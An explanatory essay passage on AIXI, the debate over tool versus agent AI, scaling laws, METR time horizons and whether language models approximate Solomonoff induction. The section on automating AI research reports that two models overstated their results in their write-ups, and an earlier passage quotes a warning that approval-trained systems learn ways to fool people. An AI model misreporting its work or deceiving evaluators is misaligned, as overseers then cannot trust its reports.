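Drexler's argument differs from the incentive argument in two ways. First, he was writing about safety and compared two ways of organising a powerful technology once it exists. He did not discuss which theories researchers would work on in the meantime, and his AGI agent could be a patchwork as easily as a formal design. Second, he did not conclude that such agents would never come. He wrote that military and economic competition are not in themselves reasons to build them, but that scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition are, and that good AI services would make them easier to build. He expected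 AGI to arrive unless somebody actively prevented it, but to follow powerful services instead of leading to them. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler added that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

### Competition between tools and agents

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that markets favor agents over tools. The essay answers an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates the best action and displays it for a person to accept or reject, whereas an agent takes the action itself.

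Gwern's economic case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a tool takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. If the tool becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 minutes to 11, and the person now accounts for 91% of it. Even an infinitely fast tool would save only one more minute, while removing the person would save ten. Every improvement in the tool therefore strengthens the case for letting it act alone.

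Chess went through this change in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

A further argument is that being able to act should make a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question, and so learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act, so it should never do worse. That holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, which takes data and time, as Gwern acknowledges.

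Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Drexler's services, because many could run without a person approving each step, and some would be agents with limited tasks. The two writers differ more over whether a buyer gains from one system that handles a whole job. Passing work between separate services also takes time, so by Amdahl's law these handoffs can limit how much faster the whole job gets.

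The market has since partly supported both Drexler and Gwern. AI companies now sell agents, which *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, attributes to business sense and user demand. Customers buy these agents as services, much as Drexler expected. But the same language model often does translation, programming and customer support, because developers found it cheaper to adapt one general model than to build a specialised system for each task. Most of that model's knowledge comes from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, which Gwern had himself called "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

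Gwern shows why companies would want agents, but that doesn't directly help the case for AIXI. A company that wants an agent will take whichever one works, regardless of whether its design is provably optimal on an infinitely fast computer.

### How far would commercial work go?

If nearer uses come first, they might lead to general AI or stop well short of it. Five people disagreed about this in an October 2013 discussion, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser then ran. The critics were Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, and the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei.

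Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. He meant this as a warning and made no claim about what investors would pay for. Engineers who write autopilot software need guarantees about how the system will behave, so they choose a different architecture from engineers who only want a problem solved cheaply. MIRI wanted AI to be built from the start with an architecture that allows such guarantees, and Muehlhauser did not expect the easy route to provide one.

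Amodei gave an example that fits the incentive argument. Suppose that within 10 or 20 years Google built a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex and sold access to customers, who could use it to fly a plane or steer a robot. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting such a module into a safe general AI. Yudkowsky said he would, provided that it learned in a well-understood way and made no decisions of its own, though he was "not sure you can do very much with it". In this scenario, the component would be on sale for years before anyone had a general agent to put it in.

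They then argued about how far such products would go. Steinhardt thought that customers would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down, so companies would have to find ways for it to learn them. He mentioned programs that watch a person drive and infer the driver's preferences, such as smooth roads over slippery ones. Yudkowsky replied that people had already sorted the roads into types for the program. He suggested a harder test, in which a program that had never heard of video games would watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player was trying to survive. He expected commercial systems to "stay well below human levels of abstraction" until a self-improving system suddenly surpassed them all.

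Yudkowsky doubted that a series of products would lead smoothly to superintelligence, or would teach anyone along the way how to give an AI good values. He did not make the incentive argument that companies would ignore general AI because tools paid better.

Events have favoured Steinhardt's view that the path would be smooth. Commercial language models handle abstract concepts routinely and improved through many successive products. Companies also had to teach them goals that nobody can write down, such as giving a helpful answer, and did so by training them on people's judgements. Yudkowsky's worry about values has held up better. He warned that a system trained on human approval would learn a category that includes "all the ways you fool humans". Commercial success does not remove that problem, because a fooled customer may still be satisfied.

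### What AIXI's researchers did next

The most direct test of the incentive argument is what the people who best understood AIXI's formal design chose to work on, because they were able to do other things.

| Researcher | Work on AIXI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Defined the intelligence measure with Hutter, his doctoral supervisor | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010 |
| Joel Veness | Led the work on MC-AIXI-CTW | Joined DeepMind and worked on its Atari system |
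| David Silver | Worked on MC-AIXI-CTW | Worked on DeepMind's Atari system, led its Go programs and founded Ineffable Intelligence |
| Jan Leike | Proved several of AIXI's limits | Worked on AI safety at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Marcus Hutter | Defined AIXI | Joined DeepMind as a senior researcher |

All five went to companies that train neural networks, and none built a formal general agent there. AIXI Labs is a new organisation that uses the theory to study AI safety. A commenter on its announcement wrote that some would say people who had thought hard about AIXI played key roles at the companies that scaled up AI.

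Contrary to what the argument would predict, DeepMind first applied the new methods to Atari games and Go, which have almost no commercial value compared with microchips or aircraft. It chose games because they gave clear scores and unlimited practice, and because a program that learned many of them would be a step towards general AI. It spent years on this work, funded by investors and, after 2014, by Google. Legg and his colleagues seem to have chosen neural networks mainly because the networks worked on problems that context trees could not handle, and less because they would earn money sooner.

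*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an article by Sonya Huang and Lin, partners at the investment firm Sequoia, reports that AlphaGo gained about 800 rating points in Go by playing against itself. On the usual scale, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%. Silver's team then removed the human games from the training, and the rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the stronger player should lose roughly one game in 1,800. No theorem about AIXI had given researchers choosing what to work on reason to expect as useful a result.

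Leike's career shows that researchers can be drawn to practical systems for reasons other than profit. In 2017 he, Legg and Amodei were among six researchers who trained neural networks using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One network learned to make a simulated robot do a backflip, a goal that is hard to express as a formula. Companies later used the same approach to make language models helpful, much as Steinhardt had predicted in the conversation with Amodei and Yudkowsky. Someone worried about the safety of real systems has good reason to work on the ones companies are building.

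Cole Wyeth, a founder of AIXI Labs, is making a similar move. According to the announcement, Wyeth now thinks superintelligence may come quite soon and is turning from curiosity-driven theory to more direct safety research. AIXI Labs is funded by grants, including one from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Hutter, by contrast, stayed with theory. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said that he had disliked both the logic and the neural networks of the AI he first met, but for a long time had no better idea. He spent four and a half years writing unrelated software at a company before he thought of AIXI. Asked why so few people worked on general AI from a formal perspective, he gave an answer close to the incentive argument. Research on particular problems had always made some progress, he said, and anything useful to society or industry attracted a lot of funding,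 so money was part of what drew people to specific systems. He thought universities should have protected theoretical research, but they too had come under pressure to do applied work, and theorists found it harder to get grants.

His other reasons were that earlier waves of enthusiasm for general AI had ended in broken promises, that the problem may be harder, and that the few people who worked on it had not produced much. These explanations are difficult to separate, because a field that produces few results loses its funding, which makes further results less likely.

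AIXI Labs goes further, saying that academia has "largely abandoned" algorithmic information theory, the study of program length on which AIXI rests. It suggests that this may be why academic theory has explained so little about deep learning. AIXI Labs seeks support for the subject, and it gives no count of papers or academic posts to back its claim. The claim agrees with Hutter's account of the grants, but research continues. Wyeth, Hutter, Kim and Lee all published new theorems about AIXI in 2025 or 2026. Google has been paying for some of that work, even though, according to the incentive argument, industry should have drawn people away from the theory.

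Hutter has also offered money for the predictor itself. In 2006 he launched a prize of 50,000 euros for compressing a sample of Wikipedia without losing information, and he later raised the sum tenfold. His reasoning was that better compression requires more intelligence. A better compressor can win even if nobody connects it to an agent. The prize was a sensible way to encourage progress, but by offering it Hutter also conceded the critics' point that the predictor is worth having on its own.

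### Products and general AI together

The incentive argument holds only if work on nearer uses takes people away from general AI. That is probably true of a wing optimiser, since its designers learn little about holding a conversation by improving it. It was not true of the companies that came to lead the field. DeepMind announced general AI as its aim from the beginning and kept pursuing it inside a company that earns its money from advertising. OpenAI wrote the same goal into its charter in 2018 and released ChatGPT four years later. In 2021 Amodei, who had imagined Google selling a vision module, co-founded Anthropic, which also sells access to its models while working on more general ones.

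These companies could do both because their main component was already general. A model that predicts text on any subject can answer customers' questions now, and improving it for that use also makes it a better basis for a general agent. Revenue pays for a larger model, which can do more jobs. An improved context tree would have had some of the same effect if it had been good enough to sell, but the companies' model became useful to ordinary customers long before it was close to ideal.

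Google's YouTube shows the move from component to agent on a small scale. Gwern describes how YouTube began with a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch, and later upgraded to reinforcement learning, which chooses recommendations for their effects. The company could build something closer to an agent without leaving the predictor's market, because the same viewers and advertisers paid for both.

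### Investors in distant goals

Funders don't always prefer the nearest use either. In *Fund UberTool?*, the reader plays a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. UberTool Corp plans to spend millions improving a set of tools that help to improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its developers more productive. If the incentive argument is right, the investor should refuse and back a company that sells each tool as soon as it works.

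Investors have since accepted similar plans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees.

Silver's company is an even better test, because its aim resembles AIXI's. Ineffable Intelligence, based in London, is trying to build what he calls a superlearner, an agent that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, without any human text or examples to imitate. AIXI also starts with no human data and learns only from its own actions and rewards. Ineffable Intelligence doesn't use AIXI's equation, and relies instead on scaling up the methods that succeeded at Go. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the first round of investment, call the bet "genuinely contrarian" and the date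 of superintelligence uncertain. Because they were announcing their own investment, their praise is weak evidence that the plan will succeed, but the investment is good evidence that somebody will pay for it.

Such bets make financial sense if the possible payoff is large enough. An investment with a 2% chance of becoming worth $100 billion has an expected value of $2 billion, even if it will probably return nothing. Hutter gave a similar reason for working on general AI. Asked whether he would rather solve general AI or find the final theory of physics, he chose general AI, because he could then ask it to find the theory. Some people find that prospect more attractive than putting a component to nearer uses.

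The large sums for distant goals, however, came after neural networks had succeeded at games, vision and language, and they went to people who had led that work. Sutskever and Silver could raise money without a product because of what they had done at OpenAI and DeepMind. Hutter's complaint about grants is about the earlier period, when a researcher proposing general AI had only a theory or a toy program to show. In that sense, the nearer uses did come first, and they made the distant goal believable to funders.

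Companies devoted to the formal design itself are much rarer. One example is the start-up Q Labs, which, according to the comment under AIXI Labs' announcement, wants to create AIXI in the literal sense. One such company shows that "never" was too strong, but not that talent or money has moved back towards formal designs.

### Method and timing

The incentive argument combines two predictions, which have turned out differently. The first is that able people will work on whatever gives useful results early and will not stay with formal general agents. The careers of AIXI's own researchers support this, although success on hard problems attracted them at least as much as sales did. The second prediction is about timing: critics of AIXI who made the argument in the 2010s expected slow progress through a long succession of separate technologies, with anything like general AI far off, but a single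 family of methods took over most of the field within about a decade.

The critics got the timing wrong because all their examples were narrow. If the most profitable uses of prediction had been wing design and chip routing, companies would have built excellent optimisers for each, and general AI might have come later, as the critics expected. The most profitable use turned out to be text, which covers nearly everything people know about, so companies competed for customers by trying to build the most general model. Incentives are enough to predict that people will pursue profit, but not which product will sell best, and here the date of general AI depended on which product did.

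The incentives against formal designs could also change. Muehlhauser pointed out that buyers of autopilot software already pay for guarantees about its behaviour, even though software without them is cheaper. If customers or regulators began to demand similar guarantees for AI agents, proofs about those agents would have commercial value.

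## How far has machine learning got without a formal design?

Few buyers of AI agents have demanded proofs so far, and developers have made much progress without them. By November 2026, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. One model finished about two fifths of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models were much weaker at work that is hard to check, such as deciding what to research. Developers had no theory that predicted this progress. They relied on a rule of thumb from the history of AI and on curves fitted to experiments.

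### The bitter lesson

The rule of thumb comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a simpler method that could use more computing power overtook their programs.

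In chess, one of Sutton's examples, many researchers wanted programs to understand the game as people do, and they were dismayed when deep search beat the world champion in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power, and advised researchers to build in only those.

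AIXI follows Sutton's advice exactly, since it consists of a learner and a search with no knowledge of any subject. But its computable version, AIXItl, gains almost nothing from each doubling of computing, which lets it consider programs only one bit longer. Sutton's lesson therefore favours methods that are general and also gain a useful amount from each increase in computing that people can afford.

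It is debatable whether language models fit the lesson, because they learn with a general method but from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's log loss to the resources that went into training it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early ones for language models in 2020. A later version, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), has this form:

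$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ is the number of weights in the network, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. $A$ and $B$ are constants estimated from more than 400 training runs.

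For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fractions add up to about 0.36 bits per token, which is the avoidable part of the loss. Using ten times the weights and ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computing and reduces the avoidable loss to 0.18 bits. Another hundredfold increase in computing reduces it to 0.09. Each doubling of computing removes roughly a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss.

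The formula also helps developers decide how to spend their money. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in proportion, and that existing models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, which did better than a model four times its size trained with a similar amount of computing. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

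Scaling laws were the nearest thing practical developers had to AIXI's theorems, but they are empirical. Solomonoff's bound on total log loss is proved for every computable sequence, whereas a scaling law is fitted to experiments and can be contradicted by later ones. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, rechecked Hoffmann's fit, found mistakes, and raised the estimate of $E$ from 2.44 to 2.62 bits. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range and cite cases where simple ones failed.

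In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a more general theory is emerging, built partly on simple laws of this kind. This theory, which they call "learning mechanics", would describe coarse averages over the training process and make predictions that experiments could refute. It would explain how networks learn, whereas AIXI's theory defines what an ideal learner would conclude.

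More computing is only part of the reason for recent progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that for the past decade computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these multiply to roughly a tenfold gain every year, and algorithms account for nearly half of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the improvement in algorithms came from an accumulation of many small changes, which is typical of a field that works without a formal design.

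People can't predict from a falling loss which tasks a model will be able to do, so they have to test trained models to find out. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or much more slowly.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises its test results as a single number called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. The model itself may finish them much sooner.

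METR first times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, that probability is one half.

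In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, they would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Instead, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

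A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of success on tasks of 6.75 hours and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that there is no official 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

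The trend has held up better than the individual numbers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for METR often having only a few human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would change a 27-hour horizon to 12 or 62 hours.

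Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in ability.

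The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR calls them much "cleaner" than paid labour and found that agents did worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's for the same models.

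These ratios depend on how a general capability index is converted into hours, and on what people ask for. If nobody could have completed a fifth of the requests, no system could score above 80%. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to attribute to measurement alone, and it agrees with METR's own experience with messy tasks. The horizon is best read as a measure of progress on well-specified work.

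### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, drew the projects from fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The index is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

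The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the strongest earlier models in the same comparison (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This is better evidence of generality than a coding test, because the projects are varied and nobody designed them to suit a machine. However, on nearly three in five projects, the client would still have been better off with the professional.

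Epoch AI has run a similar test on its own office work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Such a score can overstate how useful a system is, because a chart with the right data, colours and labels but the wrong scale might meet most of the requirements and still be unpublishable. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two strongest available, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

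### Where trained systems fall short

Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program can run code or check proofs millions of times. It can't score the choice of a research direction, which people may need years to evaluate. AIXI's equation assumes that a reward arrives in every cycle, so the theory doesn't help developers find one.

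METR's update of November 2026 included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Invention is harder still to train for. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models an open research problem for which people had recently found a good solution. The solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two of the models had never seen this method and had to find something as good on their own, running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement,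 and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

The test covers only one difficult invention. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most ideas researchers try do not, so an average researcher might also have failed. The inflated write-ups are perhaps more worrying than the failure, because a laboratory that relied on them would waste time on methods that don't work. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully match the human method. They already knew of it, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent.

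Until very recently, models were also clearly weak at learning on the job. Developers normally fix a model's weights once training ends, so whatever it learns during a task has to be in the text it is working from or in notes it keeps. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model improves when it repeatedly plays a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence of learning. Within months, three newer models improved substantially over ten games, and Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* put their gains close to those of human players. However, ten games is a short period of practice compared with the years over which an employee keeps learning.

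Very long histories cause a related difficulty. Standard language models compare each token with every earlier token, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Developers therefore limit how much a model can take in at once, and often have agents replace older material with a summary. The agent then loses anything the summary omits, unless it can look it up again. AIXI, by contrast, uses its complete history in every decision, which is one reason nobody can run it.

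Small error rates compound over long plans. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will complete a 100-step plan only 37% of the time. Agents do notice and repair many of their errors; otherwise they could not reach horizons of 27 hours. For the MirrorCode benchmark, Epoch AI and METR let agents work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The best score by July 2026 was 56%.

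### Forecasts and results

In an early 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, most of them academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran the survey and published the results in its report, *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*.

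It is too early to say whether that forecast was right. The weaknesses in judgement and invention are the kind that many sceptics expected. Besides scaling up, developers have added much more reinforcement learning, tools and software for long tasks, and a respondent could fairly call some of this new. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on varied paid work in thirteen months, along with AI proofs of famous open problems, makes it hard to argue that current approaches were close to their limits.

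People who forecast numbers have had more to learn from. At the start of 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from 5 for the previous leader, and Cotra responded with a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In November METR reported 27 hours, which suggests her original guess was good, though the tasks had changed by then. A single new model can be well above the trend without changing the trend much.

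The AIXI theorist Cole Wyeth bet money with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting very rapid AI development, that the length of tasks AI could complete would grow more slowly than Kokotajlo expected. Wyeth conceded after Opus 4.6's score came out, writing that Kokotajlo had "easily won", though both had hoped Wyeth would win.

Wyeth once suspected that language models were good for little except seeming smart. Wyeth later admitted having underestimated how far models that reason step by step in text could improve, and having doubted that the techniques behind text prediction would also work for reinforcement learning. After losing the bet, Wyeth thought advanced AI would more likely than not arrive very early, but allowed that it could take much longer.

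Wyeth also concluded that expertise in AIXI may help less with such forecasts than direct experience with the models. This is reasonable, because the theory describes what an agent could do with unlimited computing, while the bet depended on how much developers would gain from the next tenfold increase in computing.

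## Are large language models approximations of AIXI?

AIXI's theory was little help in forecasting the progress of language models, but it may still help explain why they work. Pretraining pushes a network towards a Bayesian mixture over the sources of its text, and AIXI's predictor is a Bayesian mixture over all programs, so a language model roughly approximates the predictor. Nobody knows how rough the approximation is, and an early attempt to measure this found large gaps in most of the models tested. Calling a language model an approximation of the whole agent is much harder to defend, because developers train it to solve a different problem.

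Hutter and four colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the case for the comparison in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review in the journal *Entropy*. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's log loss on a text equals the number of bits needed to compress the text with that model, so better prediction is better compression.
2. A network that learns from many sources reaches the lowest possible loss by predicting as a Bayesian mixture over those sources would.
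3. If the sources are random programs, that mixture tends towards Solomonoff induction.

All three are theorems, though the second assumes perfect training and the third assumes unlimited computing. Drawing a conclusion about language models from them also requires the conjecture that text written by people is varied enough to stand in for the output of random programs.

### From probabilities to bits

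Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its predicted probability. It keeps the slice for the token that comes next, divides that slice the same way, and repeats this until the message ends. Suppose the message is "the cat sat" and the model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4.

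| Word | Probability | Slice that remains | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cat | 1/8 | 1/4 to 5/16 | 3 bits |
| sat | 1/4 | 1/4 to 17/64 | 2 bits |

The last slice is 1/64 wide, which is the product of the three probabilities. Every number whose binary digits begin 0.010000 lies inside it, so the six bits 010000 identify the whole message. A recipient with the same model can divide the line the same way and read off the words. The log losses also add up to six bits. If a better model had given each word a probability of 1/2, three bits would have been enough. When the slices don't line up exactly with binary digits, rounding adds at most two bits to the whole message, however long it is.

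The conversion also works in reverse. If adding the letter "e" to a file makes the compressed version two bits longer, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/4. Even gzip, a standard compression program, can therefore serve as a predictor.

### Text models that compress pictures

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used arithmetic coding to test whether models trained on text had learned anything more general. They cut a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech into 2,048-byte pieces. The models' weights stayed fixed, so a model could adapt to images or sound only by picking up patterns within each piece. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

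| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (designed for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (designed for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Network of 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla, which had learned almost entirely from text, compressed images and speech better than the specialised formats did. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) PNG still did worse than Chinchilla, at 58.5%, when it could process the whole image file at once. The small network compressed text well but more than doubled the size of everything else, so training on text is not enough by itself to compress other kinds of data. The *Entropy* review says this ability to transfer from text begins somewhere between 20 million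 and a billion weights, a range nobody has yet studied closely.

These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and adding that to the compressed images gives about 14,000% of the original size. In Solomonoff induction, the length of the whole program counts, so a network this large looks like a very poor explanation of a gigabyte of images.

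A sender could shorten the message by leaving out the weights. If the recipient runs the same short training program and updates the network as the data arrive, the message only has to be as long as that program plus the log losses summed over training. Both sides then have to run the training, which takes a great deal of computation, but the description can be short. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a network's design and training method together. A finished language model should be compared with AIXI only after AIXI has been given the same training data.

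### Bayesian prediction in a fixed network

In a simple example, half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each training sequence comes from one coin drawn at random. After a single head, there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, so the right probability for another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two heads it is about 0.89. These predictions minimise average log loss, so training pushes a network towards them even though nobody has programmed Bayes's rule into it. The weights stay fixed after training, but the predictions still adapt to whichever coin produced the sequence.

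Researchers call this *amortised* inference. Training does most of the computation for the Bayesian calculation in advance, so the network then needs little compute for each answer. The network's predictions match those of the Bayesian mixture exactly only if the network is large enough to represent the mixture and training finds the best weights.

Neural networks can come close to ideal Bayesian prediction in small tests where the exact answer is known. In 2020, a team that included Legg found that networks trained on coin flips matched the Bayesian predictions, and that their internal states tracked the number of heads and tails. Later networks, trained on sequences of 256 symbols, learned to imitate context tree weighting, the predictor in MC-AIXI-CTW, almost perfectly at that length. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, however, transformers (the type of network behind most language models)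 failed badly while context tree weighting continued to work, so they had not learned a version of the algorithm that worked beyond the range of their training.

Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for a language model, so researchers check for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. In the coin example, the forecast probability of heads is 0.82 after one head. Another head would raise it to 0.89, and a tail would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, these average 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is the current forecast. A Bayesian forecaster cannot expect its forecast to rise or fall on average. As the *Entropy* review reports, Fabian Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically broke this rule. The review responds that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only from a perfectly trained network. That is correct,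 but no real network is perfectly trained, so the theory's proponents need to specify how large a departure would count against it.

### Learning from random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues took the third step of the argument literally and trained networks on the output of random programs. The universal prior is defined by running random bits as programs, so a perfect predictor of this output would perform Solomonoff induction. The team had to limit the programs' length and running time, but they proved that the resulting mixture approaches the universal prior as those limits rise.

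Most random programs print nothing interesting, which makes them poor training material. Grau-Moya's team therefore replaced the coin flips with a simple statistical model of what programs look like, which produced 137 times as many useful programs. They also proved that if every program keeps some chance of appearing and some technical conditions hold, the new mixture is exactly the universal prior of a different reference machine, so the change is harmless in theory.

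The networks then compressed data from tasks outside their training, such as reversing a string or doing modular arithmetic, better than they otherwise would have. The experiment shows that the approach can work, but the networks and tasks were small, so whether it works at larger scale remains open. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) continues this work by examining how robust these trained predictors are.

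The *Entropy* review extends the result to language models. Code, mathematics and literature come from many complicated processes, so a large collection of them might serve as a biased sample of what programs can produce. The review describes this as arguably the strongest theoretical justification for pretraining, but also states that no body of human text covers the output of every program. The theorem requires such coverage, so it does not strictly apply.

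Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee is weaker than it seems. It makes choosing the training data equivalent to choosing a reference machine, and that choice can add many bits to a predictor's loss or, as with the dogmatic priors, permanently mislead an agent.

### Planning by prediction

AIXI also has a planner, while a pretrained network does no explicit search. Elliot Catt and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 how prediction could take over most of the planner's work. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ (zeta), over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It chooses its next action by this rule:

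$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

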